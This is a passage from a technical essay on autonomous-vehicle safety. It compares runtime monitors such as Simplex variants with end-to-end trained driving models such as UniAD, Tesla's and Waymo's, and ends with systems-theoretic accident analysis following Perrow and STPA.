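However, the guarantee depends on the values chosen for the limits. If the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance in the example would rise to 54.35 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that traffic could not flow normally on that assumption. They suggest that regulators set the values. They promise only that the car will not cause an accident, not that it will avoid every one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing if they swerve into it.

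Road conditions make it harder to choose good values. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that safe distances differ so much between an icy hill and flat, dry tarmac that nobody would want a car that always assumed the worst conditions. If the rear car in the example is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², while the front car has reached dry road, the safe distance is 95.5 metres. A rear car that hasn't detected the ice will keep a distance of 29.35 metres and can crash while obeying the rules. The paper proposes a new equation for such cases, but a car using it would still have to estimate the road's grip.

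### Layers of monitoring and mitigation

A full design has several layers, because a following-distance rule only addresses one kind of danger.

| Layer | What it can catch | What it cannot catch | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | A dead camera, frozen or late images, missing values | A clear image that the model misreads | The car ignores a working sensor |
| Detection of unfamiliar data | Scenes unlike the training data, such as a flooded road | Mistakes in ordinary-looking scenes | The car slows or stops where it could have coped |
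| Plausibility checks on outputs | A pedestrian who seems to jump ten metres between images | An error that is steady and physically possible | The car discards a correct report of an unusual event |
| System-level envelope, such as a minimum following distance | A dangerous plan, whichever model caused it | A danger that perception has missed | The car brakes for no reason |
| Fallback manoeuvre, such as pulling over | Nothing by itself, but it limits harm after an alarm | A late alarm, or a place where stopping is dangerous | The car blocks traffic or another vehicle hits it from behind |
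| Remote staff | Situations that need judgement, such as a police officer directing traffic | Anything that happens within seconds, or that the car does not report | Staff lose time and answer real calls more slowly |

Remote staff can be very useful once a car has stopped, but they cannot replace an automatic fallback. If an employee needs three seconds to understand a video image and respond, a car moving at 20 m/s travels 60 metres in that time.

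The layers that check individual models also often lack the right answers to check against during operation, as Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works on monitoring. A car, for example, cannot look up whether the pedestrian it detected was really there. Monitors therefore watch for changes in the inputs or in the pattern of predictions as indirect signs that accuracy has fallen. These signs produce both false alarms and missed faults, because a model can handle an unfamiliar scene correctly and fail in a familiar one.

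Even a real model error may not make the system unsafe. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (*System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, 2024) give the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but keeps a safe distance from it. They argue that a monitor should predict whether the whole vehicle is about to break a safety requirement, which would avoid alarms about harmless mistakes.

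False alarms are a serious problem because a monitor makes so many checks. If a car's monitor checks ten times a second and wrongly orders a stop once in a million checks, the car makes an unnecessary stop about every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day makes 360 unnecessary stops a day. If real emergencies that need the monitor occur once in 10,000 hours, the fleet has only one a day, so nearly all its emergency stops are mistakes.

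Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for three alarms in a row, but this delays real responses by 0.2 seconds. In the following-distance example, the response time would rise from 0.5 to 0.7 seconds and the safe distance from 29.35 to about 35.3 metres. If the cars kept the old distance, the guarantee would no longer hold.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) recommends safety monitors and several different lines of defence, but warns that these can add complexity and give attackers more targets. It also advises engineers not to assume that the layers fail independently. Experiments and accidents can help show whether they do.

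### The monitor must also perceive the world

The main objection to this approach is that a monitor needs accurate data about what is around the car. The following-distance formula needs the position and speed of the car in front. If the perception models miss that car, a monitor that relies on them will treat the road as clear. Giving the monitor its own trained perception models does not obviously help, since those models would be just as hard to verify.

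Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) reply in *Perception Simplex* that a monitor needs to perceive much less than a planner does. Avoiding a collision requires detecting which parts of the road are occupied, but not distinguishing a pedestrian from a post. An object's height matters only if the car might fit underneath. This task is simple enough for Depth Clustering, a lidar algorithm that needs no training. It measures the slope between neighbouring laser points and treats steep rises as obstacles and gentle slopes as ground.

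From the geometry of the laser beams, Bansal and colleagues worked out which obstacles the algorithm is certain to detect. An obstacle at distance x must have a height of at least kx + c, where k and c depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. Distant obstacles therefore have to be taller. If regulators specify the smallest obstacle a car must avoid, engineers can calculate how far away the algorithm will detect it, and so how fast the car may travel:

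v = √((bL)² + 2bD) − bL.

Here v is the highest safe speed, b is the car's braking deceleration, L is the longest delay before it brakes, and D is the detection distance minus a safety margin. Bansal and colleagues used a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, about the height of the back of a saloon car. They calculated a limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, which implies that D is about 21 metres.

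This limit depends more on how hard the car can brake than on how quickly the monitor responds. Bansal and colleagues measured worst-case monitor delays totaling 0.048 seconds, almost five times the figure in their calculation, but using the longer delay lowers the limit only to about 17.4 m/s. On a wet road where the car can brake at 5 m/s² at most, the limit falls to about 14.5 m/s, or 52 km/h.

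While the car is driving, the monitor compares the obstacles detected by Depth Clustering with those detected by the trained models. If the models have missed one that the car might hit before it could stop, the monitor applies the brakes. Otherwise, the models keep control.

Bansal and colleagues first tested the detection algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, of which 7,565 posed a risk of collision and were far enough away for the algorithm's guarantee to apply. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of these and flagged 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and counted none as real misses. In 153 cases the label was larger than the obstacle or in the wrong place, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two. This is encouraging, but many of the labels show the same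 vehicles in successive images, so they are not independent. Even if all 7,565 were, the result would only show that the algorithm misses fewer than about 1 obstacle in 2,500, so the safety argument has to rest mainly on the geometry.

They then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car using Baidu's Apollo 5.0 approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. In a third of the runs, they deleted the obstacle from the output of Apollo's models. At speeds below 17.71 m/s, the monitor did as well as an ideal system that braked from the first moment. Above that speed, it had more collisions than the ideal system.

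The guarantee covers only obstacles that are tall enough, stationary or moving away, and within lidar range. The lidar must be working, and fog shortens its range. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from ground, not the later steps that filter out noise and draw boundaries around each obstacle. The monitor also can't determine what the car should do about an obstacle that the models have found. If a deer jumps into the road and the models miss it, the monitor brakes. It stops intervening once the models detect the deer, even if the car then hits it, because the monitor can't determine whether swerving would cause a worse crash.

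### Letting the monitor use the model's output

Perception Simplex also brakes too often. It has no information about where the lanes are, so it may stop for a car parked beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) presents an improved design that lets the monitor and the trained models exchange information.

When the monitor finds a planned action unsafe, it sends the planner information about the obstacle and requests another plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check; otherwise, the monitor brakes. The monitor also takes lane estimates from the trained model. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores obstacles further away.

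Safety standards normally forbid a monitor from relying on unverified information. Bansal and colleagues prove that a monitor can use such information without weakening the safety guarantee if the information is independent of the function the monitor protects. They define independence to mean that neither output feeds the other, directly or through other components. A monitor protecting an obstacle detector therefore can't use the output of an early processing step that also supplies the detector, because one fault there could mislead both. It also can't use anything calculated from the detector's output, because this would create a loop that their proof doesn't cover.

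The guarantee applies when obstacle detection fails but lane detection works. If both fail, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex, and the increase isn't always small. As an invented example, suppose a lane error causes a crash with probability 0.5, a missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.9 if nothing intervenes, and a lane error misleads Synergistic Simplex's monitor with probability 0.5. The crash probability is then 0.95 for the model alone, 0.5 with Perception Simplex and 0.725 with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues call the increase marginal and argue that a car with faulty lane detection would be dangerous anyway.

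Their definition of independence is also weak. In their test system, one end-to-end network detects both lanes and obstacles. Neither output feeds the other, but both come from the same camera and lidar data, so the same glare or gap in training could make both wrong.

They tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of system and situation. To imitate the model missing an obstacle, they recorded its driving on an empty road and replayed it with an obstacle present.

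| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle near the car's lane |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | Collided in all 10 runs | Finished all 10, in 10.5 seconds on average |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions, but finished none | No collisions, finished 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, but finished none | No collisions, finished 7, in 15.1 seconds on average |

Lane information clearly reduced unnecessary stops. It didn't help when an obstacle was straight ahead, partly because the researchers ended each run when the car stopped, and partly because this model couldn't accept requests for a new plan. They tested replanning separately in another simulator, nuPlan, where the car finished 29 of 39 runs. The lidar and other sensors always worked, there was no other traffic, and no experiment combined both directions of communication. The results therefore support the two mechanisms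 only separately, and in far easier conditions than a city street.

### Replacing the controller behind the monitor

If safety depends on the monitor, a team should be able to retrain or replace the planner without repeating the safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (September 2026) worked out when this is possible in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, and found that a common kind of monitor does not allow it.

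A monitor that tests each proposed action separately can become less protective when the planner responds to each rejection by proposing something else. Suppose the monitor wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous actions. If every proposal is dangerous and the monitor's errors are independent, the probability that it has accepted one after k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. This happens even if the planner isn't searching for the monitor's errors. Retrying would add no risk if the errors were perfectly correlated, so that the monitor accepted either all of the dangerous proposals or none, but engineers can't rely on that. A new planner that retries more often could therefore invalidate a safety argument that was sound for the old one.

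Wan and colleagues prove that three conditions are enough to prevent this. First, the monitor must work out the whole set of permitted actions without using any information from the planner, and the team must limit the probability that this set contains a dangerous action. Second, the planner must have no other way to control the vehicle. Third, engineers must have shown in advance that the fallback works from every state the permitted actions can lead to. The limit on the overall risk is then the same for any planner, including a hostile one or one that the team swaps in during a journey, although a worse planner makes the car stop more often.

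The upper limit on the overall risk is the sum of the monitor's risk at every step and the risk that the analysis of the fallback is wrong. With ten decisions a second and a risk of one in a million per decision, the limit for an hour's drive is 3.6%, which is far too high. Wan and colleagues recommend a fixed calculation of the permitted set, so that only the estimate of the vehicle's situation is uncertain, and a single limit on that estimate's error over the whole journey.

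The theorem covers a new planner, but not necessarily a new perception model. Synergistic Simplex would fail the first condition because its monitor takes lane positions from the trained network. A team that replaced the network would have to check the lane output again.

Wan and colleagues also show that no monitor can make up for poor sensors. Take two situations that need different decisions, such as a dry road and one with invisible ice. If the sensor readings are exactly alike, a monitor that lets the car continue at full speed on 99% of dry roads must also let it do so on 99% of icy ones. If the readings differ slightly, the monitor can do slightly better. More generally,

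α + β + δ ≥ 1,

where α is the risk of permitting a dangerous action, β is the probability of needlessly refusing a safe one, and δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly.

### Monitors with corrupted measurements

The sensors discussed so far have been limited but not compromised. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, October 2026) examines what happens when an attacker controls some of the measurements. In the mobile phone network it considers, a trained model manages the traffic and a monitor can switch to a verified fallback. Many of the monitor's measurements come from phones, and an attacker can easily obtain phones.

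Suppose the attacker controls q measurement channels, and the monitor cannot identify them. Al-Eryani proves that, with noise-free measurements, the guarantee holds only if the monitor could still determine the safety-relevant quantity after losing any 2q channels. For example, if three sensors measure the same distance and one gives a false reading, the other two agree, so the monitor can rely on them. With only two sensors, the monitor receives two different distances and cannot tell which is false.

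If the condition doesn't hold, the guarantee fails abruptly. The attacker can make a safe situation and a dangerous one produce identical measurements, so no detector can tell them apart, however much data or computing power it has. A monitor can still preserve safety by switching to the fallback whenever the measurements are consistent with a dangerous situation, but this lets the attacker force unnecessary switches. Verifying each phone's identity doesn't help, because a genuine phone can accurately report conditions that its owner created on purpose.

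Trusted measurements are the best defence. In Al-Eryani's example network, the monitor could tolerate two corrupted channels. With three measurements that the attacker couldn't influence, it could tolerate corruption of all six remaining channels. The monitor can also tolerate more corrupted channels if it only has to determine which side of the safety limit the system is on, rather than its full state. These numbers come from one network and don't apply directly to cars, but they suggest that a car's monitor would benefit more from a few well-protected sensors than from many exposed ones.

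### Standards and a taxiing experiment in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and there is a published standard for it. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) advised drone makers on how to show regulators that such an architecture keeps a complex function within safe limits. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) treats a trained model as one such function. The model may still behave unexpectedly, but the monitors should stop this from affecting the aircraft's safety.

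ASTM, an international standards organisation, removed the restriction to unmanned aircraft in its next version, F3269-21. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a function safe at the design stage, so it can apply to commercial products whose makers didn't follow traditional aerospace standards. Although makers can avoid the strictest requirements for the model, ASTM requires the components of the safety architecture to meet the level of assurance set in a safety assessment.

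A taxiing experiment by Sharifi and colleagues shows how hard this can be. In their simulation, a neural network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the runway centreline, and the aircraft steers to reduce that distance. It must stay within 5 metres of the line. The safety score is the actual distance minus 5 metres, so an aircraft 4.2 metres from the line scores −0.8, and a score of zero or more is a violation.

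Their monitor predicts this score over the next few moments from its recent values, the network's outputs, and conditions such as cloud and sun angle. It predicts a range of possible scores and raises an alarm based on the worst of them. Sharifi and colleagues compared four forecasting models on this task and on a simulated lane-keeping task. The Temporal Fusion Transformer predicted imminent violations most accurately and ran fast enough to be practical.

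The monitor doesn't need access to the network's internals, which is useful when an aircraft maker buys the network from a supplier. But the monitor is itself a trained model, so engineers can't verify it in the way Simplex requires. They could verify a much simpler monitor that compares the aircraft's satellite position with the 5-metre limit. To leave time for a correction, however, that monitor would have to raise the alarm well inside the limit, so it would sometimes stop an aircraft that was already steering back towards the line.

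## The case for training the whole system together

A monitor can reject a dangerous plan, but it does not improve the models that produced it. Supporters of end-to-end training want to improve those models by using errors in the plan to adjust every stage, from the sensors onward. The survey *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists this joint optimisation of perception and planning as one of the approach's advantages over modular designs.

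One complaint about separate stages is that a hand-designed interface passes on only what its designers thought a planner would need. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo, says that nobody can simply list the variables a good driver needs. If the stages train together, an earlier model can pass on a vector, which is a list of numbers whose meaning emerges during training. Some of the numbers for a pedestrian might represent the position of the head or arms.

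Training components separately can also optimise the wrong objective. Toyota Research Institute's *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) warns that a model trained to predict movements accurately may do well on people who are easy to predict and poorly on jaywalkers. Suppose 99 of 100 pedestrians stay on the pavement and one steps into the road. Model A is wrong by 0.2 metres for each of the 99 and by 3 metres for the one who steps out. Model B is wrong by 0.3 metres for each of the 99 and by 0.5 metres for the one who steps out. A's average error is 0.23 metres and B's is 0.30, so a team that trains for average accuracy will prefer A, although B is much safer.

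Finally, errors build up from one stage to the next. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) points out that prediction models usually learn from correctly labelled bounding boxes, but in a car they receive a detector's imperfect ones. A model trained only on perfect boxes has had no chance to learn what to do when a box jumps or disappears.

### How a planning error reaches perception

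End-to-end training repeats the following steps many times:

1. The system takes the sensor data from one moment of recorded driving and runs every stage in order, ending with a plan.
2. The training program calculates the loss by comparing the plan with the path the human driver took. Engineers may add a penalty for collisions.
3. The program works out how a small change in each of the planner's inputs would change the loss. This rate of change is called the gradient.
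4. The planner's inputs are the prediction stage's outputs, so the program continues the calculation backwards through prediction and then perception.
5. It slightly adjusts the weights, which are the numbers that determine each stage's behavior, in the direction that reduces the loss.

For a weight w in the prediction stage, the calculation is

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂s × ∂s/∂p × ∂p/∂w,

where L is the loss, s is the planned speed and p is the predicted position of a pedestrian. The factor ∂s/∂p measures how much the plan depends on the prediction. If the pedestrian is about to step into the road, moving p by a metre might change the planned speed by 2 m/s. If the pedestrian is well behind the car, it changes nothing, so the factor is zero and the planning error leaves that prediction alone. Training therefore concentrates on the predictions that matter for driving.

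This works only if each step's output changes gradually with its input. Apollo's 0.5 threshold for the colour of a traffic light fails this condition, because raising a probability from 0.40 to 0.41 would still leave the colour unknown. The gradient is therefore zero, and the error cannot travel any further back. Engineers have to replace such rules with smooth calculations, but they can keep conventional planning. *DiffStack* keeps separate modules for prediction, planning and control, and uses planning and control algorithms that gradients can pass through.

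A jointly trained system does not have to be one opaque network either. Engineers can have the perception stage also report objects and lanes, compare those reports with labels, and train on a combined loss such as

total loss = planning loss + λ × perception loss.

Nothing keeps the intermediate values readable if λ is zero, but perception trains almost separately if λ is very large. Understanding AI quotes Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo as telling an interviewer, "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end."

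### UniAD

The best-known early demonstration is UniAD, which Hu and colleagues presented in 2023. It converts images from six cameras into an overhead map of the surroundings with 200 by 200 cells. Four modules use this map to track road users, find lanes, predict movements and predict which cells will be occupied. A planner then produces a path for the next three seconds. The modules exchange vectors of 256 numbers, but they also produce boxes, lanes and predicted paths that people can inspect. The loss is the sum of the losses for all five tasks.

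Hu and colleagues tested several versions on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives.

| Version | Average distance from the human driver's path | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five tasks with shared image processing but separate outputs | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Planner without the other four modules | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Planner with tracking, lanes and movement prediction | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
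| All five modules connected | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

The full system had a 44% lower collision rate than the planner alone. A system whose tasks shared image processing but were not connected to each other did worse than one with no tasks besides planning. This supports the view that the other modules should be designed to improve planning.

The experiment is weaker evidence for joint training itself, because it did not test the same connected modules trained separately. To save memory, Hu and colleagues also froze the image network and the part that builds the overhead map while they trained the planner, so training on planning errors did not change these early stages. Some of the improvement came from a hand-designed correction, used only during operation, not training, that moves the finished path away from cells likely to be occupied. In a separate comparison by Hu and colleagues, this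 correction lowered the average collision rate from about 0.73% to 0.53%.

In one scene, the tracker missed two vehicles, but the planner still took them into account because it also received the overhead map. A planner that relied only on a list of tracked objects could not have done this. But when a large trailer blocked the whole road, every module performed poorly.

A later design suggests that good planning does not require readable stages. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) dropped the hand-labelled perception tasks and reported a collision rate of 0.43% at three seconds, against 0.71% for UniAD. Engineers may still want those stages for testing and diagnosis.

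### Closed-loop tests

When a model is tested on recorded data, its plan never changes what the cameras show next. A real car that drifts towards the kerb has to plan its next move from a worse position, so small errors can grow. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out each plan and generates new sensor data from the result.

Good results on recordings were a poor guide to closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven models and found no significant correlation between how closely a model's plans matched the human paths and its closed-loop score. UniAD's plans were the closest to the human paths, but its closed-loop score was the second lowest. Earlier researchers had matched the best nuScenes results with a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration.

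Most of the recent closed-loop results come from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or other offence. In results collected by Wang and colleagues, UniAD scored 45.81 and completed 16% of routes without an offence, while the newer SparseDriveV2 scored 89.15 and completed 70% without one. These scores show that end-to-end models have improved a great deal, but both systems are trained end to end, so comparing them can't show whether joint training is better than separate training.

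UniAD's score may also be too high. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's controller often replaced a model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. When they prevented this on a ten-route subset, UniAD's score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while the score of a similar model, VAD, stayed at about 52. A car that ignored its sensors and followed the route at 5 m/s scored 48.57. The researchers also noticed that UniAD perceived and predicted well, but its planner made little use of the results. Joint training lets a planner use everything perception has found, but does not guarantee that it will. On a different simulator benchmark, *DriveE2E* (2025), UniAD had the best closed-loop result of five models, so its ranking depends heavily on the test.

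*UniTeD* (2026) compares the two approaches more directly. Replacing separate perception and planning with a unified design raised the score by 2.8 points on NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks a single four-second plan against recorded traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) scored 95.3 on the same benchmark, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. NAVSIM is a better test than measuring distance from a human driver's path, but other vehicles do not react to the plan, and the model never has to recover from its own mistakes.

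Other work from late 2026 suggests that separate components can still help a jointly trained system. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) added a layer after VAD that revises its plans and controls how the car carries them out. On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, the driving score rose by 13.63 points and collisions fell from 117 to 97. With the same settings, the layer also reduced UniAD's collisions.

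In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the gradient beyond the plan, through a model of how the vehicle responds to steering, throttle and brakes. Their system scored 86.7 on Bench2Drive, 3.3 points above an established alternative, and drove much more smoothly. They also replaced the usual controller with a learned one, so the longer gradient may not explain the whole gain.

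Joint training also corrects only what the loss measures. *Lao Siji* (2026) improved openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, by training it on situations its own driving produced in simulation. The overall score rose, but the training included no target for slowing down, and every version still had front collisions in 12 to 18 of 433 scenes.

### Tesla, Wayve and Waymo

Tesla argues most forcefully for end-to-end training. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that Tesla had used a modular approach because it was much easier to debug, but found human values very hard to put into code. In a post reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he added that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is ill-defined. Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him saying that in an end-to-end system, gradients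 flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". It also gives his example of deciding whether to drive around a puddle. Writing a rule for every such choice would be hard, but a network can learn how to make these choices from human driving.

Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, also wants one general network. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that building a separate network for each application would overload the company, so it needs one that adapts quickly to what each customer wants. However, Wayve's design may be less uniform than its marketing suggests. Understanding AI pointed out that Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and that the company had written about training an emergency reflex in simulation.

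Waymo also trains end to end, but keeps distinct components. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one part of its model combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. A third uses the outputs of both to predict other road users' behavior and propose paths. The parts exchange learned vectors, and error signals pass backward through all of them during training. The model also outputs objects and road layouts in readable form. The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller models to imitate it.

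A separate layer in the car then checks each proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as an independent "hard backstop" that enforces physical limits and traffic laws. But it also describes the layer as AI-based, so it is not the simple, provable monitor that the Simplex architecture requires. According to Waymo's 2025 description, the component that proposes paths also produces signals for validating them, so the component and the layer may share some errors.

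Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Neither that article nor Waymo's post gives test results to support this, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants would favour its own head start. All three companies now support end-to-end training. They and Mobileye, which uses a compound design, disagree mainly about how many components to keep and how much to check separately.

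### Objections and replies

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's 2016 argument about data relies on multiplying the failure probabilities of a system's parts. But engineers can do this calculation without training the parts separately, as long as they can count each part's failures. For example, if a car's jointly trained system reports the vehicles it detects, engineers can count the ones it misses.

The reply has limits. A planner that also receives other data from perception may respond badly to a vehicle that the car has correctly reported, and counting missed vehicles would not reveal this. Parts that share a network may also fail together more often. The 2016 example combined three one-in-a-million errors and assumed that earlier ones barely raised the probability of later ones. If errors instead became a thousand times more likely, the same formula would give a combined probability of one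 in a billion. The team could measure that factor only by observing several parts fail together, and it hoped to avoid waiting for such rare events.

Later theory on training data has mixed results for models that apply one learned rule repeatedly, using each output as the next input. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed does not grow with the number of steps if the training data show the correct result of every step, but can grow in proportion to it if they show only the final answer. As an exception, *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a case where many different rules all lead to the same final answer, so learning the answer takes no examples but learning the rule takes many. Neither result applies directly to a driving system, because its stages do different jobs, but they suggest that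 labels for intermediate stages can save data. A jointly trained system can use such labels, as UniAD does.

Faults are also harder to locate. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes modular systems as more transparent and better suited to failure analysis. Readable outputs recover part of this advantage, since Waymo's engineers can check whether perception reported every object it should have. But these outputs don't fully explain the plan. UniAD's planner might swerve around something missing from its object list, and the list would not explain why. Engineers would have to change parts of the input and rerun the system to find out what the plan depended on. Locating faults can be hard with separate models too, as the blender caption showed.

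The need to revalidate everything after retraining is perhaps the most serious objection. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly updated two planners with new kinds of driving data and compared them with the originals. One original planner passed 32 of 56 closed-loop scenarios. After an update to all its weights, it failed 19 of those 32 and passed only four that it had failed before. Across 24 series of updates, no final version was measurably better than the original in closed-loop driving. Yet for one planner, the updated version scored better than the original in half the series when both were compared with recorded human paths.

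These planners received lists of objects, so the losses occurred without any change to perception. Separate training therefore doesn't remove the need to retest the whole car, although an end-to-end update may change perception and planning at once. Mixing old examples into the training can help. After one method of updating, the other planner failed 28 scenarios it had previously passed and passed two it had previously failed. When the training included stored examples from earlier groups of data, it failed only one it had previously passed and again gained two. This advantage largely disappeared when Li and colleagues presented the groups in reverse order, so a team still has to test each update.

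### What remains of the four practices

Like GM's shared core, end-to-end training removes most of the loose coupling that SEI recommended. A team can keep a few large components and firm boundaries around the whole model, but it loses some freedom to buy a component from a supplier and replace it later.

Monitoring and mitigation are still possible, and they matter more because engineers can inspect less of the reasoning behind a plan. But if the monitor uses the trained model's outputs, as in Synergistic Simplex, the team must recheck those outputs after every retraining.

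A team that trains the whole system together can checkpoint a single model version instead of tracking dozens. It still needs the sensor data and intermediate outputs to investigate a decision, and the training data for every stage to trace an error to its source.

Automated validation becomes the main safeguard against a bad update. Waymo retrains its system on improved versions of its poor driving, tests the changes in simulation and releases them only after a safety review. A team that follows this approach has to test the whole system for every update, and depends heavily on tests that can detect what the update has made worse.

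## The case for analysing the whole system and its operators

Tests of an updated driving system can show whether the car still meets its requirements, but not whether those requirements were right. They also usually leave out the staff who answer the car's requests for help, the company that sets the staff's targets and the supplier of the car's maps. Some safety analysts therefore treat safety as a property of the car, these people and these companies together, and warn that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed.

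*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how Mars Polar Lander's engines shut down too early even though no part of the spacecraft had broken. The lander used the engines to slow its descent, and its software had to shut them down as soon as sensors on the legs detected the ground. The sensors were so sensitive that unfolding the legs produced a false signal. This was expected, but nobody had put it into the software's requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor, and it shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

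### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a pessimistic version of this view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises the two dimensions he used to compare systems. Interactive complexity is the potential for components to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot immediately see or understand. Tight coupling means the parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one rapidly affects the rest.

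A line of cars driving close together is tightly coupled but simple, since everyone knows what will happen if the first one brakes. Training several entangled models in a laboratory is complex but loosely coupled, since the team meets plenty of surprises but has time to investigate them. Perrow argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, which he called a normal accident.

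Perrow's notion of coupling concerns how fast trouble spreads during operation, whereas SEI's advice addresses a different kind. A car with easily replaceable models can still be tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, because a detector's mistake can affect the brakes in a fraction of a second.

Perrow also argued that safeguards can cause accidents, because each one adds complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow also cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. He concluded that nobody should build complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be catastrophic.

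*Perrow's 'System Accidents'* objects that complexity and coupling are lasting conditions, which can't produce an accident without a triggering event. Engineers can therefore work on the triggering events as well as the conditions.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, accepts much of Perrow's diagnosis but is more hopeful. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue that he wrongly treated redundancy, or backup equipment, as the only engineering remedy. Engineers can also make a system simpler, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors, restricted the handovers between them and kept aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. Engineers can also prepare for accidents without foreseeing every cause, as they do by putting lifeboats on ships.

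These remedies involve trade-offs. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that complex, tightly coupled designs often do more and run more efficiently, and that engineers alone cannot decide how much risk is acceptable. A robotaxi company could avoid many surprises by driving slowly on a few simple streets, but it would have fewer customers.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses commands using a process model, which is its current information about the state of the process. An accident happens when the controls fail to keep the system within its safety limits, often because the process model is wrong. The lander's software, for example, had wrongly recorded that the spacecraft was on the ground. Leveson still counts broken parts as causes, but also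 includes missing feedback, badly chosen requirements, weak regulation and commercial pressure.

### STPA at a road closure

Leveson turned this account into a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It is now used well beyond aircraft and cars. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies it to a medical robot, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to the danger of people losing control over AI.

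Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in a city, and one night a crew closes a street to dig a trench. Road closures have led to real incidents with Waymo's cars.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, which here are death or injury and delays to emergency services. They then define hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. The hazards here include the car entering a closed stretch of road and the car stopping where it blocks an ambulance. Leveson and Thomas advise against mentioning causes such as a faulty camera at this stage, because analysts may then overlook less obvious ones. The analysts next restate each hazard as a constraint, such as "the car must not enter a closed stretch". They also need a constraint for when prevention fails, such as "if the car enters a closed stretch, it must detect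 this and stop before it reaches the workers or the trench".

Next, they draw the control structure, which sets out who or what can influence the car and what information each needs.

| Part of the system | What it does | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
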